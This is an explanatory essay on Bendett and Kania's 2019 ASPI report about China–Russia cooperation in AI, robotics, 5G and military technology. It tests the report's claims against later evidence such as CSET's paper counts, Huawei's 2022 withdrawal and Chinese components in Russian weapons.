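# "A new Sino-Russian high-tech partnership": Bendett and Kania's 2019 report on China–Russia cooperation in AI and military technology

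## What is the report, and what prompted it?

*A new Sino-Russian high-tech partnership* (2019), by Samuel Bendett and Elsa Kania, surveys how China and Russia were cooperating on advanced technology at the end of the 2010s. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, published it on 29 October 2019 through its International Cyber Policy Centre. The report focuses on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. It covers artificial intelligence and robotics, fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks, biotechnology, online media and the digital economy.

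Each author specialises in one of the two countries. Bendett, a native Russian speaker, worked on Russian drones, military robots and AI at CNA, a US defence research organisation. Kania worked on Chinese military innovation at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, and held a non-resident fellowship at ASPI while studying for a doctorate at Harvard. They held these posts in November 2019, when they gave a briefing on their findings. NSI's *A New Sino-Russian High-tech Partnership* (2019) summarises that briefing.

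Bendett and Kania argue that the two countries' strengths are complementary and that American pressure pushes them together. Russia has skilled engineers, mathematicians and weapons designers, but no technology companies on the scale of Alibaba, Tencent or Huawei. China has the companies, the capital and the market, and its technology and arms firms are eager to recruit talent. In *China, Russia Deepen Technological Ties*, an article that previewed the report, Bendett and Kania (2019) added that the Chinese military hoped to learn from Russian weapons design and battlefield experience. They also wrote that some Chinese products and know-how might be a "lifeline" for Russia while it weaned itself off Western high-tech imports.

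The pressure came through sanctions and export controls, which are government limits on selling or transferring specified technologies to certain countries or buyers. Both governments were determined to replace American products, from chips to operating systems, which Bendett and Kania count as a further motive for working together. A state's effort to replace foreign technology with domestic products is usually called import substitution. It can also work against a partnership, because Chinese technology is foreign to Russia too.

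The report's subtitle is "authoritarian innovation in an era of great-power rivalry". Bendett and Kania use "authoritarian innovation" to mean technological progress by authoritarian states, including progress in censorship and surveillance, though the main text does not define the phrase. They connect it with cyber sovereignty, the doctrine, promoted by China and Russia, that each state should control the internet within its borders. This is why they treat the partnership as a matter of human rights as well as military power, and why they end with advice to democracies.

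### From Soviet aid to Western sanctions

Technology had passed between the two countries before, almost all of it from the Soviet Union to China. In the 1950s the Soviet Union sent China equipment, designs and thousands of specialists, and took in Chinese students. Chinese arms makers reverse-engineered Soviet weapons and produced their own versions. The Sino-Soviet split, a rupture between the two communist governments that lasted from the late 1950s through the 1970s, interrupted this cooperation. It resumed on a large scale only after the Cold War.

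Arms sales led the recovery, but Russia soon resented China's copying of its weapons. T2COM (2026), a US Army command, cites as examples the Chinese J-11B fighter, which grew out of the Russian Su-27 airframe, and the HQ-9 air defence missile, which derives from the Russian S-300. Sales then stagnated, largely because Russia worried about reverse engineering and about China as a military threat, according to *An Uneasy Entente* (2019), a chapter by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which reports to Congress.

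Russia turned towards China in 2014, after it annexed Crimea and Western governments imposed sanctions. Until then, Russian leaders had held back because they looked mainly to the European market, wanted to protect their defence technology, and did not want to become the junior partner. According to the Russian analyst Alexander Gabuev, cited by the USCC, the sanctions prompted an interagency review that raised the Russian government's estimate of the American threat and lowered its estimate of the Chinese one.

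China was more guarded than official statements of friendship suggested. Its government condemned the sanctions, but after July 2014 its biggest financial institutions in effect complied with them and denied Russia financing. By 2019 China's economy was also about eight times the size of Russia's, so Russia needed the partnership more than China did.

Technology became a higher priority in China–Russia relations with Xi Jinping's visit to Moscow in May 2015, after which the two governments signed a series of agreements on new fields such as the digital economy. In June 2016, China's science ministry and Russia's economics ministry signed a memorandum on cooperation in innovation. These government agreements don't establish whether laboratories and companies then worked together.

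### American measures and the new label

By 2019 the US government was putting pressure on Chinese technology companies too. On 16 May the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States to the Entity List. Anyone sending a listed company goods or technology covered by US export rules must first get a licence. The bureau added 46 more Huawei affiliates that August.

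In October, three weeks before the report came out, the Commerce Department added another 28 Chinese organizations to its Entity List. Twenty were government entities, most of them police bureaus in Xinjiang. The other eight were private companies, including the camera makers Dahua and Hikvision and the AI companies iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime, according to the law firm Covington's notice *U.S. Department of Commerce Adds 28 Chinese Entities to the Entity List* (2019). The report mentions that Dahua and the Russian company NtechLab presented a wearable face-recognition camera in May 2019.

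Vladimir Putin described the American campaign against Huawei as the "first technological war of the coming digital age", and Bendett and Kania treat Huawei's expansion in Russia as their best example of pressure leading to cooperation. The timing only partly supports them. The US–China trade war and the Huawei listing cannot have caused the agreements of 2015 and 2016, which came earlier, though the sanctions on Russia may have. Carnegie Endowment's *Tacit Alliance* (2019) describes a similar sequence in military cooperation. Russia apparently began to press for closer cooperation soon after 2014 and initiated a three-year military road map in 2017, while for China the turning point seems to have come only in 2018, with the trade war. American pressure on China therefore explains the pace of cooperation in 2018 and 2019 better than its start.

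In this setting, Xi and Putin signed a statement in Moscow on 5 June 2019 that called the relationship a "comprehensive strategic partnership of coordination for a new era", a title the report quotes at its start. The last four words were new. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account, *Xi Jinping Holds Talks with President Vladimir Putin of Russia* (2019), Putin used the rest of the title to describe the existing relationship.

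The title is a diplomatic rank and creates no duty to fight. "Comprehensive", as used in Xinhua's *Joint statement of the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2019), covers politics, security, economic cooperation, cultural exchange and international affairs. The statement commits both sides to strengthen cooperation in military technology, hold joint exercises, and make 2020 and 2021 joint years of science, technology and innovation. It also opposes unnecessary restrictions on high-tech exports in the name of national security, a complaint that closely fits the American measures. But the two governments list non-alignment among their principles and declare that the relationship is not directed against third parties.

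The underlying 2001 treaty between China and Russia has no collective defence clause. It obliges the two countries not to attack each other and to consult when threats arise. In October 2019 Putin nevertheless called the relationship an allied one. Chinese officials continued to avoid the word "ally", according to the Carnegie Endowment article.

### The military relationship in 2019

Bendett and Kania treat military ties briefly, as background to the civilian and dual-use projects that fill most of the report. Some of their examples had progressed much further than others.

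The firmest example of cooperation is China's purchase of the S-400, a Russian long-range air defence system. China was the first foreign buyer Russia approved. The USCC dates the purchase to 2014 and estimates the price at $3 billion for two regiments' worth of equipment. China received the first set in May 2018, and delivery of the second began in July 2019. Under a separate 2015 contract, China bought 24 Su-35 fighters for about $2.5 billion. (CSIS's *The Changing Nature and Implications of Russian Military Transfers to China* dates both contracts to 2015 and puts their combined value at $5 billion.) Bendett and Kania conclude that China was still fairly reliant on certain Russian defence technologies, and cite aircraft engines as a traditional example.

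The United States responded to the purchases with sanctions under the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act, a 2017 law that provides for penalties against anyone who knowingly makes a significant transaction with Russia's defence or intelligence sectors. On 20 September 2018 the State Department sanctioned the Equipment Development Department, the procurement arm of China's Central Military Commission, and its director, Li Shangfu. The U.S. Department of State's *Notice of Department of State Sanctions Actions* (2018) specifies that the Chinese department lost access to US export licences and to foreign exchange and bank transfers under US jurisdiction. The order also froze any property it held in the United States, and the US government barred Li from the country. Deliveries continued despite the sanctions. Because this measure penalised a Chinese body for dealing with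 Russia, it fits the report's thesis better than the separate campaigns against Russian banks or Chinese telephone makers.

Russia was helping China build a missile warning system, but the size of the project was unknown. Such a system uses radars and satellites to detect ballistic missiles soon after launch. Only the United States and Russia had one. Putin told a Valdai Discussion Club conference about the project on 3 October 2019 and said that it would "radically enhance China's defense capability", RFE/RL reported. Bendett and Kania write more cautiously that Russia "plans to aid" the work. Nobody outside the two governments knew whether the help extended to radars, satellites, the software that processes their data, or all of these.

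The Carnegie Endowment article suggests a reason why Russia could help China build a system for detecting missile launches without much risk to itself. If relations between the two countries broke down, Russian planners would worry most about Chinese ground troops and shorter-range missiles, and the system would make neither more dangerous. It would, however, complicate matters for the United States. The article also raises the possibility, still speculative in 2019, that the two countries might one day link their systems, so that stations in northern Russia would warn China and stations in southern China would warn Russia.

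Bendett and Kania are even more tentative about Syria, where Russian forces had been fighting since 2015. They write that access to Russian lessons from the war "may prove extremely valuable" to China. There is some evidence that the exchange had begun. Russian soldiers reportedly shared their experience of the war at Vostok-2018, a very large Russian exercise that Chinese troops joined in September 2018. The analyst Richard Weitz, whom the USCC quotes, mentions the deployment of brigade-sized forces, supply over long distances and the protection of bases abroad. These are lessons about expeditionary operations, which Russia could teach without transferring technology.

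Bendett and Kania judge Chinese drones "far more advanced" than those in Russian service. The Russian military was still unwilling to acquire them and chose to try building its own medium and heavy combat models. The refusal is an early sign that import substitution could outweigh partnership, even where the two countries' strengths were complementary and the need was military.

The two armed forces were also drawing closer in ways that involved little shared technology. In July 2019 two Russian and two Chinese bombers flew the countries' first joint patrol, over the Sea of Japan and the East China Sea. In September the defence ministers agreed to sign documents on military and military-technical cooperation. "A new Sino-Russian high-tech partnership" describes no joint military AI project among these examples. The AI cooperation it covers was civilian or, as with the Dahua camera, meant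 for police and security guards.

### A catalogue from public sources

Bendett and Kania accurately describe their work as an "initial mapping" of a growing network. They gathered public information from governments, universities and companies and sorted it first by channel, such as official dialogues, science parks and investment funds, and then by industry. The main text has 133 notes and relies on official statements, company announcements and interviews with executives. The preview article links to similar sources, including the Russian outlets TASS, Izvestia and Rossiyskaya Gazeta, as well as Sputnik, China Daily and a Chinese ministry. The New York Times and the pollster Gallup are among its few Western sources.

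This method suited a subject on which little systematic work existed, and because Bendett and Kania each specialized in one of the two countries, they could follow both sides of a deal. But several of those outlets belong to the two states, which had good reason to advertise their friendship. Bendett and Kania note that Russian media usually present high-tech dealings with China in a positive light. Press releases cover signing ceremonies but seldom mention projects that lapse, so a catalogue built from announcements will tend to overstate the extent of cooperation.

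The report also puts very different things side by side. Huawei's research centres in Moscow and St Petersburg, with 400 and 150 staff, were working operations. The 2016 memorandum was a statement of intent, and the idea that Huawei might replace Android with a Russian operating system was only under discussion. Bendett and Kania usually make the status of each item clear, but they do not grade the items or weigh them against each other, and they state no rule in the main text for what to include.

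Bendett and Kania did not set out to measure results. The report does not count joint papers, patents or products, or compare the partnership with either country's links to the United States or Europe, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the partnership was large or small by international standards. According to NSI's summary of the November briefing, Kania said it was often hard to tell from the outside which parts of the partnership were real and which were a façade.

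## What cooperation did the report find, and how deep did it judge it to be?

Bendett and Kania found China and Russia cooperating through five channels: official dialogues, science and technology parks, joint investment funds, contests, and academic exchange. Most of their examples date from 2016 or later. The table lists one or two examples from each channel and the stage each had reached when the report came out.

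| Channel | Example | Stage by October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | Annual Innovation Dialogue between China's science ministry and Russia's economics ministry, with over 100 companies at the first | Three meetings since 2017, and a joint work plan for 2019–2024 |
| Science parks | Innovation centre in Harbin, north-east China | Open, with 19 resident companies |
| Science parks | High-tech centre at Skolkovo, Russia's state-funded innovation hub | Agreement of December 2017 on land and financing |
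| Joint funds | Joint innovation fund of $1 billion | "Officially established" in July 2019, according to the report |
| Joint funds | Fund of up to 100 million yuan (about $14 million) for Russian companies entering China | Partnership between a Russian and a Chinese investment firm |
| Contests | China–Russia Industry Innovation Competition, with entries such as a flying robot | One round, in September 2018 |
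| Academic exchange | Road map between the two academies of sciences | Agreement of July 2018 on six projects |

Bendett and Kania count the parks among the most tangible signs of cooperation, but say it was too early to gauge their success. The report has no figures for what the parks' tenants went on to develop or sell.

The $1 billion fund was less advanced than the report suggests. On 5 June 2019 the two countries' ministers signed a memorandum of understanding to set it up, according to China's Ministry of Science and Technology's *China-Russia Signed MOU on Technology Innovation Fund* (2019). TASS reported that two state investors, the Russian Direct Investment Fund and the China Investment Corporation, would finance it for eight years. In mid-September those investors had only just agreed the key terms, and the billion dollars was a "target capital", meaning money they hoped to commit,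 according to the Sovereign Wealth Fund Institute's *RDIF and CIC Agree to Form Russia-China Technology Investment Fund* (2019). *Huawei plays star role in new China-Russia AI partnership* (2020), a Nikkei Asian Review article that the Russian software association RUSSOFT reposted, describes the fund as already running by September, with $1 billion to spend and AI research as its priority, but the investors' own wording is the better guide.

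The academies of sciences moved slowly too. In June 2018 they signed a framework agreement that left the details to later, more local agreements, according to the Russkiy Mir Foundation's *Russian and Chinese scientists to join for the sake of mega science* (2018). The road map followed in July and included brain research and AI systems modelled on the brain, a field in which the Russian side openly regarded China as a leader. Almost two years later, in May 2020, CEBSIT, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed a memorandum on this research with two Russian partners. That July it held a three-day workshop, which more than 60 Russian scientists joined online. The institute's own account, *China-Russia Workshop on Neuroscience* (2020), ends by recommending that the two sides create special funds for joint work, which they still lacked.

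Bendett and Kania also name five priority sectors for cooperation: telecommunications, robotics and AI, biotechnology, new media, and the digital economy. Some of the largest commitments were in the digital economy and had little to do with joint research. Tencent had installed more than 600 racks of servers in a Moscow data centre over the previous year. In late 2018, Alibaba began setting up a $2 billion e-commerce venture with the Russian internet company Mail.ru, with Russian investors in collective control. In biotechnology, a Russian holding company, a Chinese life science company and a joint investment fund had agreed to create a genetics laboratory in Russia. In new media, officials discussed how to respond if Western platforms removed Russian and Chinese outlets, and Russia's deputy minister for digital development said the two countries would then have to create new distribution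 channels.

### Artificial intelligence and robotics

The report lists many AI and robotics activities, but most are meetings and agreements. In August 2017 the Russian Association of Robotics reached agreements, backed by ministers of both countries, with the China Robotics Industry Alliance and the China Electronics Society. The associations' members were still looking for joint projects at the time. The Russian association's president, Vitaly Nedelskiy, had attended the World Robot Conference in China alone the year before. In 2017 he brought seven companies, almost all of them for the first time. Zhu (2017), in *Russian robotics companies prefer Chinese partners*, quotes his hope that the next year's delegation might be larger and "find some cooperation projects".

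Talks continued in October 2017, when experts from both countries met in Harbin to explore joint work on robotics and intelligent manufacturing. In April 2018, at a workshop on industrial robots in Russia, the Chinese participants advised their Russian colleagues to ask the state for help. Bendett and Kania don't name any robot that came out of these meetings.

Bendett and Kania also mention a "Sino-Russian Big Data Headquarters Base Project", through which the two countries sought to share more data. At a forum in Harbin in September 2017, China and Russia signed an agreement on the big data industry, meant to help businesses learn about markets and control risk, according to China Daily's *China and Russia cooperate on big data industry* (2017). The following July, a Harbin cloud-storage firm, Guoyu Group, promoted a "Sino-Russia Big Data Base Construction Project" at a trade fair in Yekaterinburg,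 according to China Daily's *Harbin firm signs $30m smart city project* (2018). Given the similar names, this is probably the same project. If so, it was a commercial scheme that still needed promotion in mid-2018. The report also describes a related project to use natural language processing, the branch of AI that handles human language, to help Chinese and Russian businesses trade across the border.

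The wearable face-recognition camera that NtechLab and Dahua presented in May 2019 was much further along. NtechLab supplied the recognition system and Dahua the camera, which had a maximum range of 3.5 to 4.5 metres depending on the light. According to bne IntelliNews' *Russia develops a major face-recognition scheme*, the device picks out faces in a video stream and sends the data to a server, which compares them with a database of wanted people and returns an alert for any match. NtechLab planned to manufacture it to order. The business daily Vedomosti reported that Russia's Interior Ministry was testing it. In Meduza's *Russian police reportedly begin testing compact face recognition cameras* (2019), a company representative confirmed that NtechLab had built the device for law enforcement but denied that the ministry was involved, and said the tests were with private security companies.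 Either way, a working device existed. Each side had contributed what it was good at, as Bendett and Kania's argument would predict, though buying in a camera is a fairly shallow form of joint development.

In June 2019 the state news agencies Xinhua and TASS unveiled a Russian-speaking AI news anchor in St Petersburg to mark 70 years of diplomatic relations, according to Xinhua (2019). The Chinese internet company Sogou developed it with the agencies and supplied the speech synthesis and image technology. Bendett and Kania warn that such anchors can contribute to authoritarian propaganda. The report gives no evidence of how much TASS used the anchor or whether anyone watched it.

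In August 2019 Huawei signed a cooperation agreement on AI with Russia's National Technology Initiative, a state programme for high-tech development. Bendett and Kania also mention in their preview article a document signed that September to set up an accelerator that would help neural-network products enter the Chinese market.

This catalogue includes no joint military AI programme. Bendett and Kania infer military relevance from the nature of the technologies, which they describe as having "clear military and commercial significance". The inference is reasonable, since software that recognises faces or steers a robot can have both kinds of use, but it doesn't show whether the two armed forces were working on such software together. As of February 2020 they had "yet to openly collaborate on military AI", according to the article that RUSSOFT reposted, and nearly all the Russian experts its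 reporters interviewed opposed sharing military AI with China. Valentin Makarov, RUSSOFT's president, argued that Russia could not risk sharing it because nobody could guarantee that the friendship would last. Secret work remains possible, but the report offers no evidence of it.

### Huawei: what existed and what was planned

Huawei is the best case for checking how much of the partnership was real, because the company published targets and reporters followed them up. In August 2019, it already had research centres in Moscow and St Petersburg, with 550 staff between them. It planned to open three more centres and hire 500 people by the end of that year, and to hire more than 1,000 others within five years. Walsh (2019), in *Sanctions-Hit Huawei to Open New R&D Centers in Russia*, traces all of these figures to a Vedomosti report, which cited an unnamed Huawei representative. The representative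 did not say what the new staff would work on.

Bendett and Kania give the same numbers and distinguish existing staff from planned hires, but their counts of the centres are inconsistent. They first write that Huawei had opened centres in five Russian cities since 2018, but later count two, with three more planned. The lower count matches Vedomosti's, so the higher one probably includes centres that had not opened yet.

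A year later Huawei had grown in Russia, but by less than it had planned. It employed 800 to 900 people there, a third more than in 2019, and had four research centres, according to The Moscow Times' *China's Huawei Shifts Investment from U.S. to Russia* (2020). Growth of a third implies about 200 to 225 extra staff, against the 500 that Huawei had meant to hire by the end of 2019 alone. The longer-term target survived: the company still intended to take on 1,000 more researchers by 2024. (It would retreat from Russia in 2022.)

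Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said the company responded to the US Entity List decision by moving its US investment to Russia, enlarging its Russian team of scientists and raising their pay. His account is the most direct support for Bendett and Kania's view that sanctions were pushing China and Russia together, but he had an interest in showing that the sanctions had backfired, and he did not say how much investment Huawei moved.

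Huawei also paid for research at Russian universities. Through a programme launched in Russia in May 2019, it had sent Russian institutions 140 requests for help with technical problems. Grants ran up to $70,000 per project, in areas such as machine learning and data storage, according to Dudley's *Part Two*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. In June 2019 the company bought the face-recognition technology of Vocord, a Russian start-up, for about $50 million and hired most of its staff. The deal was large by Russian standards, but calling it cooperation obscures the fact that a Chinese company ended up with the Russian technology.

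Cooperation in telecommunications had reached the trial stage. Huawei began testing 5G in central Moscow with the Russian operator VimpelCom in August 2019, and opened a test zone there with another operator, MTS, in September. Huawei was neither the only supplier of 5G equipment in Russia nor the first to run a test zone.

Huawei's AI plans were the most ambitious and the least developed. At a Moscow conference in November 2019, Huawei (2019) set out a five-year plan to engage over 100,000 AI developers, more than 100 software vendors and over 20 universities. By August 2020, it had opened one new laboratory, at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology in March.

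Chinese equipment also entered the defence sector by a different route, as in the case of the aircraft maker MiG. In August 2019 MiG was in a legal battle with Bulat, a subcontractor that had been benefiting from Russia's drive to replace foreign technology. Bulat had supplied servers and processors made by Huawei, and MiG had refused to pay. MiG did not publicly explain why, but it had apparently asked for Chinese technology in the first place. Bendett and Kania doubt that Russia truly trusted Huawei's systems and suggest that it might have to rely on them for lack of better alternatives.

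### The authors' judgement

In 2019 the Chinese and Russian governments were calling themselves partners in science, technology and "shared innovation". Bendett and Kania write that this label had to some degree been "primarily rhetorical and symbolic", but that it had also "corresponded with progress and greater substance over time". Their criticism is of the label, not the projects themselves. They describe the partnership as increasingly institutionalised, though they call many of the dialogues and parks "relatively nascent". They forecast that high-tech cooperation would probably deepen and accelerate in the near term.

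Their evidence supports the claim about institutions better than the claim about substance. Annual forums, work plans and funds show that both governments wanted cooperation and were assigning officials to arrange it. The report contains much less evidence of results. Most of the activities that were clearly under way, such as Huawei's laboratories and Tencent's servers, were business operations by Chinese companies in Russia.

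Bendett and Kania also concluded that China was the dominant partner, which fits that pattern. Russia lacked technology giants, and its few highly profitable companies were close to the government and nearly monopolies. Contacts with China therefore went through a small number of powerful offices. Bendett and Kania thought the real test would be whether cooperation could spread to smaller firms, which often had better technology.

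### Obstacles

Some Russian companies did not want Chinese parts. Evgeny Dudorov, who ran Android Technologies, the maker of the humanoid robot FEDOR, said in February 2019 that the company avoided Chinese robotics components "due to their poor quality". The company's chief designer expected to sell no more than a few pieces of any component in China before imitations appeared. The designer preferred medical robots, whose value lies in software and treatment methods that are harder to copy.

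Bendett and Kania were not very worried about Chinese copying of Russian technology in general. They thought Russia was less anxious about it than other countries, perhaps out of resignation, and that China's public promises to protect Russian intellectual property might point to a détente. This was too optimistic. In December 2019, less than two months after the report, the Russian state arms conglomerate Rostec publicly accused China of copying everything from fighter jets to missile systems. Alexey Maslov, a professor at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, told Nikkei that many Russian AI companies feared being copied too, and that some of those working in China registered in Singapore or Hong Kong for extra protection.

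Bendett and Kania saw more concern about scientific talent. In September 2019 the head of the Russian Academy of Sciences, Alexander Sergeev, worried that China was starting to attract Russian scientists with better pay and conditions, and was becoming a "big brother" to Russia in science as well as in the economy. Unlike the other problems, this one gets worse as cooperation succeeds, because the more laboratories a company like Huawei opens in Russia, the easier it becomes for Russian researchers to work for China without leaving home. Many of the best young scientists in both countries still preferred the United States.

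The head of Russian Venture Company, a state investor, said the two sides had not worked out how to get Chinese money into a Russian venture fund. The joint funds described in the report may have faced the same problem.

Russia also continued to depend on Western technology, which it obtained directly or through intermediaries, and was not always keen to accept Chinese substitutes. Chinese companies still had to follow Russian law. In 2017 Russia's telecoms regulator blocked WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, because the company had not registered with the government.

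American pressure, which Bendett and Kania say encourages cooperation, could also divide China and Russia. In January 2020 China signed a "phase one" trade deal with the United States, agreeing to buy more American goods in return for lower tariffs. Maslov said that Russia's political elite saw the deal as a sign that China would back down where Russia would fight, and so was less willing to trust China with advanced technology.

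### How Bendett and Kania revised their view

In their talk of November 2019, Bendett and Kania were more guarded than in the report about how long the partnership would last. According to NSI, they said it was too new to judge, although Kania still thought it likely to grow. They also described the exchange more plainly than the report had. China was putting money into Russian universities and consortiums in return for access to their scientists and engineers, while Russia hoped to benefit from China's skill at turning inventions into products.

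In August 2020, Bendett and Kania described further progress in *The Resilience of Sino-Russian High-Tech Cooperation* (2020). At an engineering forum in Xiamen in November 2019, the two sides had signed agreements for 15 projects, some in aviation and aerospace, with a total investment of nearly $1.1 billion. They list joint work on a fast-neutron reactor and a wide-body airliner as "apparent successes". The two countries' research foundations had also opened a joint competition for projects in basic science. The Xiamen figure has the same weakness as the $1 billion fund, since it counts only what the parties agreed to invest.

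They also cited new examples of mistrust. In October 2019 the deputy chief of Russia's General Staff faced accusations of supplying the armed forces with Chinese equipment under Russian labels. In August 2020 Russia's security services announced the arrest of the president of an Arctic research academy in St Petersburg, whom they accused of passing secrets about submarine detection to Chinese intelligence.

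The military evidence had become slightly more specific, but it showed Russia studying China as a supplier rather than working with it on a joint programme. One project at ERA, a technology park that Russia's Defence Ministry runs, was to monitor foreign research for ideas that might be useful in weapons, and the ministry was especially interested in Chinese electronic components.

The larger change was that Bendett and Kania now described the imbalance more strongly, calling the relationship "highly lopsided in Beijing's favor" because Russia could not match Chinese investment and had less and less to offer in return. At the end of 2019, China was producing 38 times as many scientific patents as Russia. Joint research had been slow to mature, partly because of language barriers, and Chinese researchers and companies were still far more closely integrated with American ones than with Russian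 ones. Bendett and Kania called the two countries "partners, not allies", still expected cooperation to deepen, and urged the US government to develop better ways to measure it.

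## Has later evidence borne the report out?

Bendett and Kania expected high-tech cooperation between China and Russia to deepen, and it did, mainly through Chinese components for Russian weapons and through research at defence universities. The civilian projects that fill most of their report did less well, and Huawei, which had the most ambitious plans, pulled back.

### How much joint AI work there was

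*Headline or Trend Line?*, published in August 2021 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), measured the partnership in AI, which the 2019 report had not done. CSET's researchers counted the English-language AI papers that Chinese and Russian researchers wrote together from 2010 to 2019, and added up private AI investment between the two countries from 2016 onwards.

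CSET found 296 joint Chinese–Russian AI papers in ten years. These were less than 0.1% of China's AI papers and about 2% of Russia's, so the joint work was a minor part of both countries' research but mattered far more to Russia's. Chinese and American researchers wrote nearly 129 times as many AI papers together, or roughly 38,000. CSET's ratios also imply that Russians wrote about five papers with Americans for every two with Chinese colleagues.

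Yet the number of joint Chinese–Russian papers was 14 times as high in 2019 as in 2010, with a marked rise after 2016. Growth was so fast because it started from almost nothing. If the count had grown at an even rate, the total of 296 papers would mean about six in 2010 and about 80 in 2019. AI research was also expanding worldwide as computing power and data became easier to get, and CSET notes that the joint papers followed this trend. Some of the increase would therefore have happened without any government agreement.

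The investment figures are harder to interpret. CSET found 12 deals worth $879 million between 2016 and 2019, plus five of undisclosed value. The yearly totals were $182 million in 2016, $517 million in 2017, $100 million in 2018 and $80 million in 2019. There was no disclosed investment in 2020, and then more than $300 million by January 2021. CSET describes this as an upward trend, but with so few deals, a single large one can make a year look exceptional. Investment also fell in 2018 and 2019 as American pressure on Chinese technology companies was growing, the opposite of what Bendett and Kania's argument implies.

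Most of the investment went from Russia to China. This fits poorly with the report's description of China as the partner with capital to spend, although a count of investment deals would not include Huawei's spending on its own Russian laboratories. For comparison, American AI investment in China fell from $13 billion in 2017 to $1.3 billion by 2020, and Russian investment had not made up the difference.

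CSET cautions that papers and investments capture only part of a much broader relationship, and that the period was too short and the data too limited for a definitive judgement. A count of English-language papers also leaves out work published in Russian or Chinese, and neither measure would capture secret military research. Even so, the gap with US–Chinese research is so wide that better data would be unlikely to close it.

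### Civilian companies after the invasion of Ukraine

Western governments imposed much heavier sanctions on Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Many Chinese technology companies then became more cautious about doing business in Russia, although they should have expanded there if outside pressure pushes the two countries together.

In *China-Russia cooperation in advanced technologies*, published nine months into the war, Lee (2022) reviewed joint work in telecommunications and AI, manufacturing and microelectronics, defence, and space. Lee found that cooperation in all of these fields was often shallower than official descriptions suggested, and that China frequently gained more from working with US allies. Robotics looked like one of the stronger areas. In 2015 a Chinese venture capital fund and Skolkovo, the Russian innovation hub, had agreed on a $200 million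 plan for a start-up incubator, an investment fund and a robotics research centre. But China's important partners in advanced manufacturing were still German and Japanese.

Huawei had made considerable progress towards its Russian goals before the war. By 2020 it had joint laboratories at ten Russian universities, working in fields including computer vision and machine learning, and Russia's first 5G networks in 2021 used its equipment. It also opened a data centre in Moscow that ran on its own processors. In March 2022 it reportedly stopped taking new Russian orders and halted deliveries under existing contracts.

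According to Lee, Huawei retreated to avoid even tighter American controls. Existing controls had already cut its revenue and slowed the building of China's own 5G network. American pressure had led Huawei to move investment to Russia in 2019, but three years later the threat of more pressure over its dealings with Russia led it to pull out. The report treats American measures mainly as encouraging cooperation between China and Russia, and this is the clearest case of their discouraging it. Russia returned to import substitution, and in May 2022 the state conglomerate Rostec announced that it would develop its own 5G technology.

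Sberbank, Russia's largest state-owned bank and one of its leading AI developers, had a similar setback. It had worked with Huawei on cloud services, but in June 2022, under American and European sanctions, it suspended transactions in China's currency. In 2024 Putin ordered closer work between the bank's AI laboratory and Chinese researchers, according to *Russia Benefitting in Ukraine War From AI Collaboration With U.S. Adversaries* (2025), from the US Army's CRINK Alliance Project. The Army paper calls this a crucial partnership but cites only the order itself and a Reuters story of February 2025 about Sberbank's plans for joint research. It names no model, paper or product that resulted. It also mentions a rumour, without supporting evidence, that Sberbank is developing military AI.

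The two states have kept making pledges. Their joint statement of February 2022 again made AI a priority. The *China-Russia Fact Sheet* (2026), by staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that the Russian nuclear corporation Rosatom signed agreements with Chinese organisations at a summit between Xi and Putin in May 2026. The agreements cover research into nuclear fusion, nuclear medicine, and photonic and quantum technologies. As with the agreements of 2015 and 2016, it will take some years to see whether laboratories act on them.

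### Chinese parts for Russian weapons

Other Chinese suppliers became essential to the Russian arms industry. At first, Lee wrote in 2022, China seemed to have served mainly as a transit point for the foreign chips in captured Russian weapons. Most of those chips came from American, European, Japanese and Taiwanese companies.

By 2026, 90% of the sanctioned technology entering Russia came through China, according to a fact sheet from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Since 2022 China had also exported $10.3 billion worth of goods on the Common High Priority List to Russia. The list covers 50 items, such as semiconductors and machine tools, that the United States, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom most want to keep from Russian weapons makers. The Commission's staff conclude that Russia could not produce its weapons without China's support.

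Bendett and Kania partly anticipated this when they called Chinese products a possible lifeline, though in 2019 the Russian military was still rejecting Chinese drones. The war weakened that resistance. The Insider's *Chinese firm markets AI-guided interceptor drones and long-range fiber-optic systems* (2026) describes a Jiangxi company offering Russian customers AI-guided interceptors and fibre-optic cable in lengths of up to 100 kilometres. Its representatives had attended a naval exhibition in Kronstadt, near St Petersburg. The Insider also reports that a supplier to the FSB, Russia's security service, sells Chinese drones as Russian-made.

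All of this is trade, and it has made Russia more dependent on China, as the report's view of China as the dominant partner would suggest. But even large purchases of components don't show that the two countries are doing joint research.

### Universities and joint papers

The evidence of joint research at universities is better. ASPI, which published the report, also runs the China Defence Universities Tracker, a database of more than 180 Chinese research institutions and their military links. When it expanded the tracker in September 2025, ASPI said that top Chinese universities had dramatically increased their partnerships with Russian institutions since 2019, especially in dual-use technology.

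ASPI gave RFE/RL, which published *China's Defense Universities Help Russia Offset Sanctions And Export Controls*, more detailed preliminary findings on the 68 Chinese universities that officially belong to the country's defence system or answer to a defence agency. According to these findings, all 68 had "deepened or dramatically deepened" their research ties with Russia since 2019, with much of the growth in aeronautics and drones. In 2026 ASPI made the more modest claim that most of the universities in the update had at least some connection to Russian institutions, and many had formal partnerships with several. The update may have covered a slightly different group from the original 68. Either way, the finding is evidence that ties deepened, but gives little indication of how much.

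Several of the partnerships RFE/RL names are for teaching as much as research. Beihang University and the Moscow Aviation Institute have run a joint master's programme since 2017, which Beihang's engine institute hopes will help China move from imitating aircraft engines to designing its own. Xi'an Technological University and a St Petersburg polytechnic set up a joint training programme in 2023. These programmes are not weapons projects, though they could matter a good deal in the long run because they train engineers who might later work together.

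The most useful recent count of papers comes from an analyst at C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates security threats. *A Marriage of Convenience* (Maggard, 2026) examines Chinese–Russian cooperation on advanced conventional weapons, meaning non-nuclear weapons with high precision, long range or great destructive power. *New report tracks how Russia helps China build better drones* (Yurchenko, 2026) reports that researchers from the two countries published 86 joint papers on drones and other unmanned systems between 2022 and 2026, compared with 36 between 2009 and 2021. The average rose from about three papers a year to about 17.

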